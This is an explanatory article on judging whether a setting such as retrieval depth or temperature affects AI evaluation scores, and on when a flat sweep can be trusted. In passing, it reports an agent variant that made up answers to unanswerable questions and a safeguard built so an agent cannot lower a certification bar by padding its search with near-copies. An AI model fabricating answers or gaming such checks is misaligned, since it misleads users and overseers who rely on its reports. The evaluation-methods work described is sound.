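# Testing whether a hyperparameter matters in AI evaluations, and when to believe a flat result

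## Why a flat curve can mean several different things

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of tasks and scores its responses. The score depends on the tasks, the underlying model, and values that the operator picks, such as how many documents the system looks up before it answers, how long an answer may be, and how random the choice of each word is (the sampling temperature). Machine-learning researchers call these values hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the parameters that a model learns in training. "Setting" is a plainer word that covers configuration values of every kind.

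To find out whether a setting matters, researchers run a sweep, repeating the evaluation at several values of the setting while holding everything else fixed. They then plot the score against the value to get a response curve. A flat curve can mean that the setting does not matter and the operator can leave it alone, which is the usual conclusion. But the curve can also be flat because the value never reached the model, the tasks were too easy or too hard for the score to change, or the test was too small to detect a change. The plot alone does not show which of these is the reason.

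### The vocabulary of a sweep

An arm is one version of the system under test. The baseline arm uses the hyperparameter's usual value, and a treatment arm uses a different value. An item is one scored question, task or episode. If items are graded only as right or wrong, each scores 1 or 0, and the arm's score is the share of items it got right.

That share is an estimate. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends thinking of the items as draws from an unseen "question universe". The evaluator wants to know the average over the whole universe, and the observed score differs from it partly because of which questions happened to be drawn.

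Chance also enters when the system runs, so the same arm can score differently on two occasions even if the evaluator changes nothing. A language model usually picks each next word at random, according to probabilities that it computes. A seed is the number that starts the random generator and so fixes its draws. In principle, the same program with the same seed gives the same output every time, but evaluators often lack that control. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how unstable model answers are, notes that most of the providers it covered don't let users set a seed, and that even an accepted seed does not guarantee identical output once the provider's infrastructure changes. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds the hardware, the task environment and the evaluation procedure to the sources of variation.

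A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for this kind of luck. For a single score, Anthropic's method is to compute the standard error (the spread of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items) and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors above and below the score. A system that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly scores 80%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Patra and Jha (2026) explain in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that if someone repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, while any particular interval either contains it or does not. In a sweep, the relevant interval is the one around the difference between two arms, and running both arms on the same items usually makes it narrower.

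### An example: retrieval depth

Suppose a team runs an assistant that answers questions from a collection of documents. For each question, a retriever ranks the passages by how relevant they look and puts the best k into the prompt, and a language model then writes the answer. The team has always used a retrieval depth of k = 4 and wants to know whether the choice makes any difference. It tests k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the same 500 questions and grades every answer right or wrong. The arm with k = 4 is the baseline, and the other four are treatments. One pass through the sweep produces 2,500 answers.

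This assistant is invented, but there is good reason to expect that changing k would affect a real one, for better or worse. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that going from two passages to five raised the share of questions for which the retriever found the right passage from 72.6% to 83.4%. But answer quality peaked at three passages and then fell, because each extra passage also gave the model more text to work through.

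### What a flat sweep looks like in print

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) presents a program that finds outliers in tables of data. An appendix contains a typical hyperparameter sweep, covering four of the program's settings. The score is the mean AUC over 47 datasets. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen outlier above a randomly chosen ordinary data point, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

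| Setting | Values tried | Mean AUC at each value | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe budget | 256, 512, 1024, 2048 | 0.7686, 0.7640, 0.7726, 0.7779 | 0.0139 |
| Axis mix weight | 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.7676, 0.7701, 0.7726, 0.7743, 0.7755 | 0.0079 |
| Spacing order factor | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.7716, 0.7732, 0.7726, 0.7734 | 0.0018 |
| Refinement steps | 0, 10, 20, 40 | 0.7768, 0.7712, 0.7726, 0.7725 | 0.0056 |

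Diop describes all four settings as flat to within 0.015 and concludes that the default values are not a narrow optimum, which may well be true. But the sweep has no intervals, so we cannot tell whether a spread of 0.0139 is chance or a real effect of the probe budget. Diop says elsewhere that a larger budget steadily improves quality but reduces speed, yet the score drops by 0.0046 when the budget rises from 256 to 512. If that description is right, the drop is due to chance, and chance can move these averages by about a third of the 0.015 that Diop treats as flat. Diop also states in the main text that halving the default budget changes the score by less than 0.003, but in the sweep the change is 0.0086.

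Whether 0.015 is small depends on what it is compared with. The program's lead over the best competing method is also 0.015 (0.777 against 0.762), though Diop treats that lead as a tie. The paper's own ablation, which adds the program's components one at a time, is harder to reconcile with calling the curve flat. All the additions together raise the AUC by 0.006, and the largest single gain, 0.007, comes from adding a set of probes along the axes of the data. In the sweep, setting the axis mix weight to 0 switches those probes off, and raising it to the default of 0.25 gains 0.005. A change of about the same size therefore counts as an improvement in the ablation but as part of a flat curve in the sweep.

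A setting can also make a substantial difference on particular datasets while the mean over 47 datasets stays flat. As a diagnostic, Diop used the correct labels to pick the best value of a single setting separately for each dataset. The mean AUC rose from 0.777 to 0.800, mostly because of a few datasets. Picking the best values after seeing the results raises the average even when the differences are due to chance, so tuning that setting could raise the mean by at most 0.023.

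### Eight causes of a flat curve

- The setting never reached the system. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the documentation page for a model released in July 2026, warns that the model ignores custom temperature values, so a temperature sweep there compares one system with itself. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, the service that passed requests on to OpenAI's reasoning models accepted a temperature of zero and silently discarded it.
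- The setting reached the system but never came into play. *Towards Open-World Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Knowledge Graph* (2025) expected no benefit from searching more than three steps deep on one of its question sets, because no question in it needs more than three.
- Another component compensated. *R²-Searcher* (2026) describes a search agent that ran more rounds of searching when each search returned one document instead of three.
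- The items had no headroom, meaning no room for the score to move. Every arm gets the easiest items right, and at the other extreme *Beyond Top-K* (2026), which compares retrieval methods on 51 questions about a long volume of public accounts, sets aside two questions whose evidence a file converter had damaged, since accuracy on those measures the converter.
- The score cancelled opposite changes. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original; in 145 of them the accuracy was identical, and in 128 of those 145 the two models still got different items right.
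- The range was too narrow. The standard retriever in *Beyond Top-K* scored 17.6% at k = 4, 17.6% again at k = 8, and 35.3% at k = 16, while in *Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (2025) an agent's success rate stayed between 82% and 84% for k = 1, 3 and 6 and fell to 77% at k = 9.
- Noise hid the effect. With few items, or with answers that vary a lot from run to run, a real difference disappears among the accidental ones.
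- The setting is inert: over the stated range and conditions, its true effect on the score is too small to care about. A candidate is the retrieval depth in *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026), a study of patent drafting, where prompts grew longer with k, as they should, and all the depths from 1 to 10 led to the same verdicts on the paper's three hypotheses.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same sweep, and they have different remedies. Using more questions reduces noise, for example, but doesn't help if the provider ignores the hyperparameter's value.

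### Three verdicts

Suppose the team has checked everything on the list except the last two entries. The setting takes effect, the items can respond to it, and the range is wide, so the remaining candidates are noise and inertness. Teams commonly run a significance test at this point, find no significant difference, and report that there is none. The test can't support that conclusion, because it only measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero, and data that fit a difference of zero may fit a difference of ten points just as well. Patra and Jha give the usual reason, which is that the study may have been too small to tell. Singh describes the extreme case, in which an evaluation has so few items that it detects no difference, whatever the truth is.

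*Beyond Top-K* gives a clear example. The paper's own search agent answered 58.8% of the 51 questions correctly, and BM25, a long-established keyword search method, answered 51.0%. The 7.8-point gap is not significant. Its 95% interval runs from 9.8 points in favour of BM25 to 25.5 points in favour of the agent, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a very large one. The paper calls this "a null result, not evidence of equivalence". An earlier version of the benchmark, with 25 questions, had found no significant difference between any two systems, but that did not show the systems were equal. With 51 questions, the agent led the standard retriever by 43 points. The added questions happened to test places where that kind of retriever is weak, as the paper acknowledges, so the larger sample does not explain the whole change.

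To go from "we saw no difference" to "any difference is negligible," researchers need a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice, declared before anyone sees the results. If the whole interval for the difference between a treatment arm and the baseline lies beyond the margin on one side, the setting matters. If the whole interval lies inside the margin in both directions, the effect is negligible by that standard, and an equivalence test checks this formally. If the interval contains both negligible differences and differences that would matter, the result is unresolved.

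"Statistically significant" is not one of the verdicts, and an example from Patra and Jha shows why. A school district tests a reading app, having decided that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost. With 100 pupils in each group, the gain is 0.30, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.58. With 10,000 in each group, the gain is 0.03. Patra and Jha chose the numbers so that both results have a p-value of 0.034, which is significant by the usual rule. Yet the small trial doesn't settle whether the app is worth buying, because its interval runs from a trivial gain to a large one, while the large trial shows that the gain is too small to justify the cost.

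### What the mistake costs

Treating an unresolved or faulty sweep as proof that a setting has no effect can leave that setting at a bad value. Every retrieval baseline in *Beyond Top-K* ran at k = 8. If the sweep had covered only 4 and 8, the curve would have been perfectly flat and 8 would have looked like a reasonable choice. At k = 16, the standard retriever answered twice as many questions correctly as at k = 8, and the paper's own agent's lead over it shrank from 43.1 points to 23.5. The full sweep took 306 answers and cost $8.07.

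People also tend to stop testing a setting once it has a reputation for not mattering, even though the conditions that made the curve flat may change. For example, an agent can make up for shallow retrieval by searching again, but only until someone limits the number of searches. A temperature value that one model doesn't use takes effect when the team switches to a model that does.

In safety work the omission can be harder to notice. An evaluator who believes a setting has no effect will look for dangerous or dishonest behaviour at only one value, so the findings do not cover anyone who runs the system at another. The belief often rests on accuracy alone, which is a poor guide to other behaviour. Two variants of the agent in *Beyond Top-K* had the same accuracy, 66.7%, but one made up answers to two of the five questions that had no answer in the document, and the other made up none. *Beyond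 Top-K* notes that five questions are far too few to establish a difference, but a sweep that recorded only accuracy would have given the evaluator no reason to test more unanswerable questions.

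## Checking that the setting reaches the system and comes into play

A few dozen requests can show whether changing k affects the assistant, so the team should send them before it generates 2,500 answers. The checks below trace a value of k from the configuration file to the decision it should change, then confirm that nothing else differs between the arms.

### Read back the value in use

A configuration file records the value that the operator asked for. On its way to the model, that value passes through the evaluation script, usually a client library, sometimes a gateway (a service that forwards requests to several providers), and finally the provider's servers. Each of these can drop or replace the value, so the team should log it as late along this path as possible. For retrieval depth, the team should log the k that the retriever received. For a model setting such as temperature, it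 should log the request that left the machine, plus any settings that the provider reports in its response.

Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, describes a case where the script did not show the values actually used. A language model tried to improve a training script by editing it, one change per trial. One mode, meant for quick runs without a graphics processor, took the batch size, the number of training epochs and three other values from environment variables, so editing them in the script had no effect. The model kept proposing such edits anyway. Wong's software rejects edits that leave the script byte-for-byte unchanged, but it missed these because they did change the text. The edits also distorted the experiment, which compared ways of giving the model a memory of past trials by counting how often it repeated bad proposals. In some arms the model got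 stuck on batch size, which partly explains their bad scores.

Providers differ in how they treat a value that a model doesn't support, and one provider's practice can change between models. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommends that developers leave temperature, top-p and top-k alone. (Top-p and top-k restrict the choice of each next word to the likelier candidates. This top-k is unrelated to retrieval depth.) Google deprecated all three from Gemini 3.6 Flash on. The service ignores them for now, but Google says that future generations will return an error. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the three parameters but doesn't state whether the model ignores or rejects them. A developer can find out by sending one request with a custom value.

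The same model can fail loudly on one setting and silently on another. According to Google Cloud, Gemini 3.6 Flash does return an error for a custom frequency or presence penalty, two settings that discourage repetition. OpenAI's reasoning models fail loudly. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error returned for a temperature of 0.2: "Only the default (1) value is supported." Another user reports that the o1, o3 and o4 families don't accept the parameter either.

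An error like that takes a developer a few minutes to fix, but the usual fix can turn it into a silent failure. The second forum user posted a line of code that removes temperature and similar parameters for every model whose name begins with "o1", "o3", "o4" or "gpt-5". The memory library mem0, which developers use to give AI agents long-term memory, had a similar rule. It treated any model with "gpt-5" in its name as a reasoning model, so it silently removed the temperature from requests to gpt-5.4-mini, which does accept one. The forum user's code would do the same. In April 2026, *fix(llms): narrow _is_reasoning_model to not match gpt-5.x variants* (rudra717, 2026) corrected mem0's rule and added a test that the temperature passes through. That test uses a stand-in for OpenAI's client, so it can show that the value leaves the library but not that OpenAI uses it.

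A setting can also be changed before it reaches the model. Vercel, a hosting company, runs a gateway that uses one scale of reasoning effort for models from many providers. For Gemini 3 models, the gateway translates "low" to low and every other level to high. A sweep over low, medium and high on that scale therefore tests only low and high, and its curve will be flat from medium to high even if the model would perform differently at medium effort. Developers who want medium effort have to use the provider's own option.

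Some of these mistakes are easy to block in advance. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a study of AI agents that search for trading strategies, used software that does not start if the configuration contains an unknown name, so a misspelled setting cannot go unnoticed. Automated tests also confirmed that each arm's configuration differed from that of its reference arm only in the setting under study.

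### Compare raw outputs at two extreme values

A log of the outgoing request can't show what the provider did with it. The next step is to run the lowest and highest values on a few items and compare the outputs as text before grading them. The team would run k = 1 and k = 16 on ten questions and save the full prompts and answers. If the prompts are the same for both values, either k is not reaching the retriever or none of the ten questions has more than one passage to retrieve. Extreme values are more likely than neighbouring ones to produce a visible change, and they don't have to be values anyone would consider using.

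Temperature leaves no trace in the prompt, so only the answers can reveal it, and answers often vary even when nothing has changed. One answer at each temperature is therefore useless: the two may well differ even if the provider ignores the setting. It is better to send the same open-ended prompt twenty times at the lowest temperature and twenty times at the highest. If the setting acts, the low-temperature answers should be much more alike. If both sets are equally varied, the provider is probably ignoring the value. The prompt must leave room for variety, since a question with a one-word factual answer may get the same reply at any temperature. (The section "Pairing the arms and sharing seeds" covers how to measure this background variation, the rerun floor.)

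### Measure something the setting must change

For the full sweep, the team needs a number that it can record on every item and that must change if the setting is working. Psychologists call this a manipulation check. It measures an intermediate step between the setting and the score, and it usually takes little work to collect because the logs already contain it.

| Setting | What to record | Warning sign |
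|---|---|---|
| Retrieval depth | Passages and tokens in the prompt | Same counts at k = 8 and k = 16 |
| Temperature | Distinct answers to a repeated prompt | As many at the lowest value as at the highest |
| Reasoning effort | Reasoning tokens per answer | No difference between two levels |
| Limit on answer length | Share of answers that stop at the limit | No answer reaches it |
| Limit on search rounds | Rounds used per question | The agent always stops earlier |
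| Added instructions or guide files | Lines that the agent opened | The agent never opens the file, or reads only the top |

The measurement has to be close to the point where the system uses the setting. *I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't*, on wshoffner.dev, describes a test that checked too early. An engineer wanted to know whether guide files in a code repository make an AI coding agent cheaper to run. The engineer made two copies of the same code, added three files to one, and ran a home-made scanner on both. The plain copy scored 66 out of 100 and the other scored 95, which the engineer took as confirmation that the treatment had registered. After 52 runs, there was no clear saving.

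The scanner had shown only that the files were in the repository. The engineer then recorded individual runs and found that the agent opened the main guide, AGENTS.md, with a command that prints the first 60 lines. The file had 142 lines, and the part most relevant to the task, an explanation of how a request moves through the program, came after line 60. The agent never opened the longest added file when working on a local copy. In another version of the test, where the agent fetched files over a network, the server logged requests for 39 directory listings and 31 source files, but none for a guide file or the README, so adding a pointer to the README could not have helped. The engineer suspects the prompt was the cause, because its example of what to fetch was a source directory.

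The engineer then shortened the guide to 59 lines so that it all fit, and the next ten runs still showed no clear saving. This second null result is easier to interpret because truncation can no longer explain it. Noise still can, since the amount of new text the agent took in ranged from 2,554 to 15,417 tokens across ten runs of the same task on the plain copy.

### Count how often the setting binds

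A setting can be passed to the system correctly and still have no effect. Many settings are limits or thresholds, and a limit changes nothing for an item that never reaches it. A setting binds on an item when a different value would have changed a decision for that item, such as which passages go into the prompt or whether an agent stops.

Gençay's study has a clear example. An agent proposes trading strategies one after another and tests each on past prices. The software certifies the best one only if its score clears a bar, which is an estimate of the best score that luck alone would produce after so many attempts:

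bar = √max(V, F) × K(N)

Here V is the variance of the scores so far, K(N) is a factor that grows slowly with the number of attempts N, and F is the setting being tested, a floor on the variance. Without the floor, an agent could lower the bar by adding many mediocre near-copies of earlier strategies, which shrink V. Because the formula uses the larger of V and F, the floor has no effect while V is above F.

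At the chosen value of 0.12, the floor was binding in 5 of the 37 runs that used the bar. Gençay then recalculated the verdicts with other floors, up to about 0.19, and each time 36 of the 37 runs ended without a certified strategy. The floor had little opportunity to change this result, however robust it looks. Raising the floor can only raise the bar, so runs that had already failed could not pass, and only the one successful run's verdict could have changed.

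The floor did matter in the situation it was designed for. Gençay replayed twelve recorded searches and inserted thirty mediocre near-copies into each. The bar, measured as a Sharpe ratio (a strategy's average return divided by the variability of its returns), fell by a median of 0.18 without the floor and 0.05 with it. A flat curve from ordinary runs would be a poor reason to remove the floor.

Sometimes simple arithmetic shows that a setting cannot affect the result. Another rule in the same study gives each search a budget of 100 units, deducts one unit per candidate, adds a reward for certain successes, and stops the search when the budget reaches zero. A separate cap ends every search after 100 candidates. Gençay tried rewards of 10, 20 and 40, found that all 34 full-length searches reached the cap each time, and concluded that the finding does not depend on the reward. But the budget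 could not run out before the cap applied, whatever the reward, so the test could not have given any other result.

Gençay could do both recalculations on recorded searches instead of running new ones, because the settings affect only how the software judges or stops a search. Recorded searches can't be used to test a setting that changes what the agent sees next, because different information could lead the agent to make different proposals, so Gençay left one such setting out of the analysis.

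In the retrieval example, the logs are enough for this check. Suppose the retriever discards any passage below a relevance cut-off and returns the rest, up to a maximum of k. Of the 500 questions, 90 have one passage that meets the cut-off, 130 have two, 110 have three, 95 have four, 50 have between five and eight, and 25 have nine or more. We can use these counts to work out how many prompts differ between two arms.

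| Comparison | Questions with different prompts | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 and k = 4 | 410 | 82% |
| k = 2 and k = 4 | 280 | 56% |
| k = 8 and k = 4 | 75 | 15% |
| k = 16 and k = 4 | 75 | 15% |
| k = 16 and k = 8 | 25 | 5% |

For 475 of the 500 questions, k = 8 and k = 16 produce the same prompt. The effect on the overall score is the share of questions where the setting changes the prompt multiplied by the average effect on those questions. If going from 4 passages to 8 raised accuracy by 20 points on the 75 questions where the prompt changes, the overall score would rise by only 3 points. The same 20-point gain on the 25 questions where k = 8 and k = 16 differ would add 1 point, or five correct answers. A flat right-hand side of the curve would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the model benefits from reading more passages.

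The team can report the result for those 75 questions separately, or add questions with many matching passages. Reporting them separately is fair if the team selects them by the number of matches, which is the same in every arm, and not by their answers. If no question had more than four matches, the arms with k = 4, 8 and 16 would be identical, and the team would have generated 1,500 answers from a single configuration. This problem doesn't arise without a relevance cut-off, because the retriever then always puts k passages in the prompt, relevant or not.

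When a setting rarely takes effect, the evaluator may have to write test items in which it does. Popoto's *Tuning Magic Numbers* describes an example from a software library that manages the memory of AI agents and has about 25 adjustable constants. The original benchmark had three hand-made scenarios with 8 to 13 records each. According to the documentation, scenarios this small cannot detect some sensitivities. The developers added fifty generated scenarios with up to 100 records, and seven more that each run the code in which a particular group of constants takes effect. The published sensitivity ratings came from those seven. In a sweep in April 2026, 6 of 26 constants showed a variance above 0.05 in a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. One of the six, a confidence threshold in the part of the library that stores learned policies, showed a variance of 0.130 in the scenario written for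 that part.

An old conclusion can remain in a document after such a change. The same documentation still lists the constant that controls how fast memories fade as "insensitive" in its notes on pairs of settings, while its main table gives that constant a variance of 0.067 and a medium rating.

### Start every arm from the same clean state

All of this assumes that the arms differ only in the setting. Wong's experiment compared three arms: no memory of past trials, a summary of them, and a summary with reasons. In one of three repetitions, the software did not restore the training script between arms, so each arm began with the script the previous arm had left. The arm with reasons inherited the best version the summary arm had found. This was the only repetition in which the arms finished in the order Wong had predicted, and Wong no longer counts it as support for the prediction.

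The restore step failed again in a larger experiment, with three kinds of memory and five seeds for each. Wong found the problem by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents of files and are identical when the files are identical. Wong discarded the results, reran all 15 campaigns, and confirmed that every one began with the same hash. The hash covers only the files that the model may edit, so for the retrieval assistant, the team would also want to record the document index, the prompt template and the model version.

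A leak between arms can create a false effect, as it may have done in Wong's repetition, or hide a real one. An agent that keeps notes from one arm to the next will carry what it learned at k = 1 into the run at k = 16, and the scores may converge. Many evaluation programs also store answers to save money and reuse them when the same question comes up again. If the program looks up stored answers by the question alone, every arm after the first will return the first arm's answers, and the response curve will be perfectly flat. The team should either switch the cache off or include k in each stored answer's label.

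Provider-side caches usually affect cost and speed, not content, but some evaluations use cost as the score. The engineer at wshoffner.dev noticed that the first run of every batch was more expensive than the rest, in both arms, because later runs could reuse text the service had already processed. Running all the baseline trials first would have made the baseline look expensive, so the engineer alternated which arm went first.

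The baseline needs a check too, because adding the code for a treatment can change the system even when the treatment is off. Gençay ran the modified software with its default settings on a reference case and confirmed that its record matched the original system's byte for byte.

### When every difference is exactly zero

Occasionally two arms get the same score on every item, so every paired difference (the treatment score minus the baseline score on the same item) is zero. This is more often a reason to look for a fault than evidence that the setting has no effect.

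If a system's outputs are random, its scores are unlikely to stay the same on every question, even when the setting has no effect. Suppose that rerunning the baseline would change the score on each question with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The probability of no change in 500 questions is then 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. At a rate of 4%, it is roughly one in a billion. An interval computed from differences that are all zero will have zero width because the data don't vary, not because the effect is known with certainty, as "Computing the paired bootstrap interval" explains.

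The raw outputs narrow down the cause:

- If the requests and the answers are both identical, the arms ran the same computation. Either the setting never arrived or it never bound, and the system is deterministic or returned cached answers.
- If the requests differ but the answers match word for word, the provider may have ignored the setting, or a cache may have supplied the answers. A deterministic system may also have reached the same answer by another route.
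- If the answers differ but the scores match, the items or the scoring may be unable to show a difference. All 52 runs in the test of guide files gave the correct answer, so accuracy could not have improved.

In *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration*, He, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran separate searches that reached the same result. Their program searches for fast designs for chips that run language models. A language model proposes designs, a simple formula estimates their speed, and a slow simulator tests the promising ones. The researchers varied three settings of the estimating component, with one run at each value, on a Llama3-8B workload. In every row of the results, the best design took 404.2 milliseconds to produce the first token and 9.03 milliseconds for each one after that.

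The number of simulator calls did change, ranging from 37 to 53 in the search for the fastest first token, so the rows are not copies of one run. Identical results are plausible here because the program chooses from a fixed menu of components and the simulator adds no noise. The researchers also found that, for the later tokens, many designs hit the same memory bandwidth limit. When they simulated 60 designs that the program had skipped, 27 were faster than the best design at that point, but by no more than 0.01 milliseconds.

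The changing call counts are weaker evidence that each setting had its own effect. The language model's proposals vary from run to run, and what appears to be the same default configuration used 37, 39 and 42 calls in three of the paper's experiments. A count of 41 or 44 at another value of a setting could therefore be chance. The 53 calls at the strictest stopping threshold are more suggestive, but He and colleagues would need repeated runs to confirm that the threshold caused the increase.

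In another experiment, the researchers removed the estimating component entirely. The search on Llama3-8B still ended at 404.2 and 9.03 milliseconds, although simulator calls for the later tokens rose from 15 to 48. On two larger language models, removing the component made the first token about 2% slower. The removal works as a positive control, a change already known to affect the score, but it did not change the final latency on Llama3-8B. Adjusting the component's settings was therefore unlikely to change the latency on that workload, and the researchers' conclusion that the method does not degrade at other values needs a test on one of the larger models.

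## Choosing tasks and scores that could show an effect

A setting can change the assistant's answers without changing the score, because the questions or the grading rule don't register the difference. Such a question set is as unresponsive as the Llama3-8B workload, where removing a whole component left the final latency unchanged. The team can detect this before the sweep with a pilot run and one deliberate change whose effect it already knows.

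### How far the score can move

Suppose that every arm gets the same 460 of the 500 questions right and the same 20 wrong. Only the remaining 20 questions, 4% of the total, can separate the arms, so no two arms can differ by more than 4 points. This limit is the headroom. Two arms would differ by the full 4 points only if one got all 20 right and the other got all 20 wrong. If the baseline gets 10 of them right, it scores 94%, and a treatment can score at most 2 points higher or lower. With a margin of 3 points, the team could then never find that k matters.

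Real effects use up only part of the headroom. A 20-point gain on the 20 open questions would add 0.8 points to the overall score. Calling this effect negligible would be fair for users who ask this mix of questions, but it would mislead a team whose users ask harder ones.

A ceiling effect occurs when scores crowd near the maximum, and a floor effect when they crowd near the minimum. A ceiling hides harm as well as benefit. For example, if the top-ranked passage always contains the answer, retrieving one passage (k = 1) will do as well as retrieving 16 (k = 16). The floor can be above zero, since a model that guesses among four options gets about 25% right. To avoid a floor effect in an experiment on compressed language models, Singh chose the 3-billion-parameter version of one model because the 1-billion-parameter version would have scored near zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics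 problems.

A benchmark can fail to show an effect even when scores fall in the middle of the scale. If every arm solves the same 250 questions and fails the same 250, they all score 50%, and the benchmark can't distinguish them. Harder questions aren't necessarily more sensitive, either. In Singh's audit of public evaluation records, the typical uncompressed model scored 37% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 49% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Compression typically changed the result on 4.8% of GPQA items and 14.0% of MMLU items. This comparison is rough because the two benchmarks may cover different mixes of compressed models, and compression changed far fewer results for the newer models in the audit than for the older ones.

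Sometimes two values of a setting would lead to the same outcome in every case the tasks contain. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, studied a program in which a language model proposes 20 decision rules per session, a verifier rejects the bad ones, and the best remaining rule is selected. They compared three levels of strictness on two problems, factory scheduling and sharing out computing work among roadside stations. The two lower levels led to the same rule being selected in all 100 sessions on the first problem and in 99 of 100 on the second.

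For scheduling, the scoring already gave minus one billion to any rule that produced an impossible schedule, so filtering out such rules could not change which rule was best in a session unless all 20 failed. Chen and colleagues had checked beforehand, on 429 test rules, that the filter levels rejected different numbers of rules, but the middle level rejected only two more than the lowest on each problem. Their main hypothesis required each level to do better than the one below it, which could not happen when two levels always made the same choice.

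### Finding responsive questions in a pilot

To find questions whose results can change with k, the team can run a pilot on perhaps 60 candidates, with five runs per question at each of k = 1, k = 4 (the baseline) and k = 16, for 900 answers in total. The repeated runs matter because a question whose result changes between k = 1 and k = 16 may also change between two runs at k = 4.

| Correct at k = 1 | Correct at k = 4 | Correct at k = 16 | Likely reading |
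|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Too easy to show a difference |
| 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Too hard, or the answer key is wrong |
| 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Needs more than one passage |
| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Extra passages do harm |
| 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Has room to move, but the changes look like chance |

Five runs are too few to classify any single question with confidence, but they are more useful for finding out what the responsive questions have in common. If most of those questions require facts from two documents, the team can write new questions of that kind for the sweep and set the pilot questions aside.

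Selecting questions and measuring the effect on the same data can make a setting with no effect look useful. Suppose a team tries to save money by keeping only the questions that the baseline got wrong, since no others can improve. If the assistant has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly at any k, the baseline gets about 100 wrong. The team runs k = 16 on those 100 and gets about 50 right, which looks like a gain of 50 points over the baseline's recorded score of zero. The baseline would also get about 50 right if the team ran it again on those questions. Its first score was zero only because the team had selected its failures, so the apparent gain is a case of regression to the mean.

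Keeping only the questions on which two arms disagreed also distorts the result. If the k = 16 arm alone answers 30 of the 500 questions correctly and the k = 4 arm alone answers 24, the difference is six answers. That is 1.2 points on the full set, but 11 points on just those 54 questions.

Rerunning both arms removes this bias, but the result still applies only to the kind of question selected. If one in five user questions needs two documents, and k has no effect on the rest, a 15-point effect on two-document questions is a 3-point effect overall. The team should convert its margin in the same way, and include some ordinary questions to check that k has no effect on them.

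### Gains and losses that cancel

Questions can respond strongly and still leave the average flat. Suppose that on a harder set of 500 questions, k = 16 answers 30 that the baseline missed, because they need several documents, and misses 30 that the baseline answered, because the extra text is distracting. If *c* is the number of questions gained, *b* the number lost and *n* the total, then:

net difference = (c − b) / n

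discordance rate = (c + b) / n

Here the net difference is zero and the discordance rate is 12%.

Singh measured both quantities in the audit's 1,707 comparisons, where compression mostly means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The median discordance rate was 12.0%, 5.4 times the median net difference of 2.2 points. When the ratio was computed separately for each comparison, its median was 3.85, excluding the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, for which it is undefined. Results on individual items changed in 128 of those 145, and the median discordance rate across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 items, the compressed model got 34 items wrong that the original got right and 34 right that the original got wrong, so a third of the results changed but the accuracy did not. Singh warns that this case comes from the older, noisier part of the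 records and that exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a small test.

Singh also ran a controlled experiment, which suggests that cancellation is worse when the arms are more alike. When it compared two compression methods with each other on four models and two benchmarks, the median ratio was 12.7. In one pairing, accuracy differed by 0.58 points, while 9.1% of items went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Neighbouring values of a setting are also very similar, so a small net difference between k = 4 and k = 8 would be weak evidence that the answers stayed the same.

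Some of a 12% discordance rate may also come from the rerun floor, which is the background variation between identical runs. The team should measure this floor before attributing the changes to k.

Whether cancellation matters depends on the decision. If the team must choose one k for everyone, all errors are equally serious, and the test questions resemble the users' questions, the team should judge k by average accuracy. A change in k that gains 30 correct answers and loses 30 leaves that average unchanged. The breakdown matters if one group of users asks most of the questions that got worse, or if the mix of questions is likely to change. It also matters if some errors are more serious than others. An assistant that gains 30 correct answers about opening hours and loses 30 about drug doses has become worse. And if the team can tell in advance which kinds of question benefit from a different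 k, it can use a different k for each kind and keep most of the gains without the losses. The team should therefore report gains and losses separately for question types it chose before the sweep.

When scores have no upper or lower limit, two items can make an average misleading. In the scheduling problem studied by Chen and colleagues, a rule that produced an impossible schedule scored minus one billion on the final test too. The language model's selected rule received this score in one session, and the randomly generated rule it was compared with received it in another. The two values cancelled, so the average difference was 0.28, which looked ordinary. With only one of them, it would have been about ten million. The researchers noticed this and repeated the analysis without the two sessions, which gave 0.37 at the lowest level of strictness.

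### Scoring rules that hide a change

The grader can also remove headroom that the questions provide. Singh's evaluation software had two rules for extracting the final number from a GSM8K answer. The strict rule requires four hash signs followed directly by the number, but a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, often put a dollar sign before the number. The strict rule therefore rejected 617 of 1,000 responses, including 336 that another extraction program marked as correct. Changing the extraction rule raised the reported accuracy on the same responses from 0.232 to 0.566.

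This example involves one model on one benchmark, but the same problem can affect sweeps in general. Under the strict rule, those 617 questions score zero however well the model reasons, so a setting that improves its arithmetic can't improve their scores. Conversely, a setting that affects formatting can raise scores without improving the arithmetic. If a higher temperature made the model leave out the dollar sign more often, accuracy would rise and the team might wrongly conclude that temperature improves mathematical ability.

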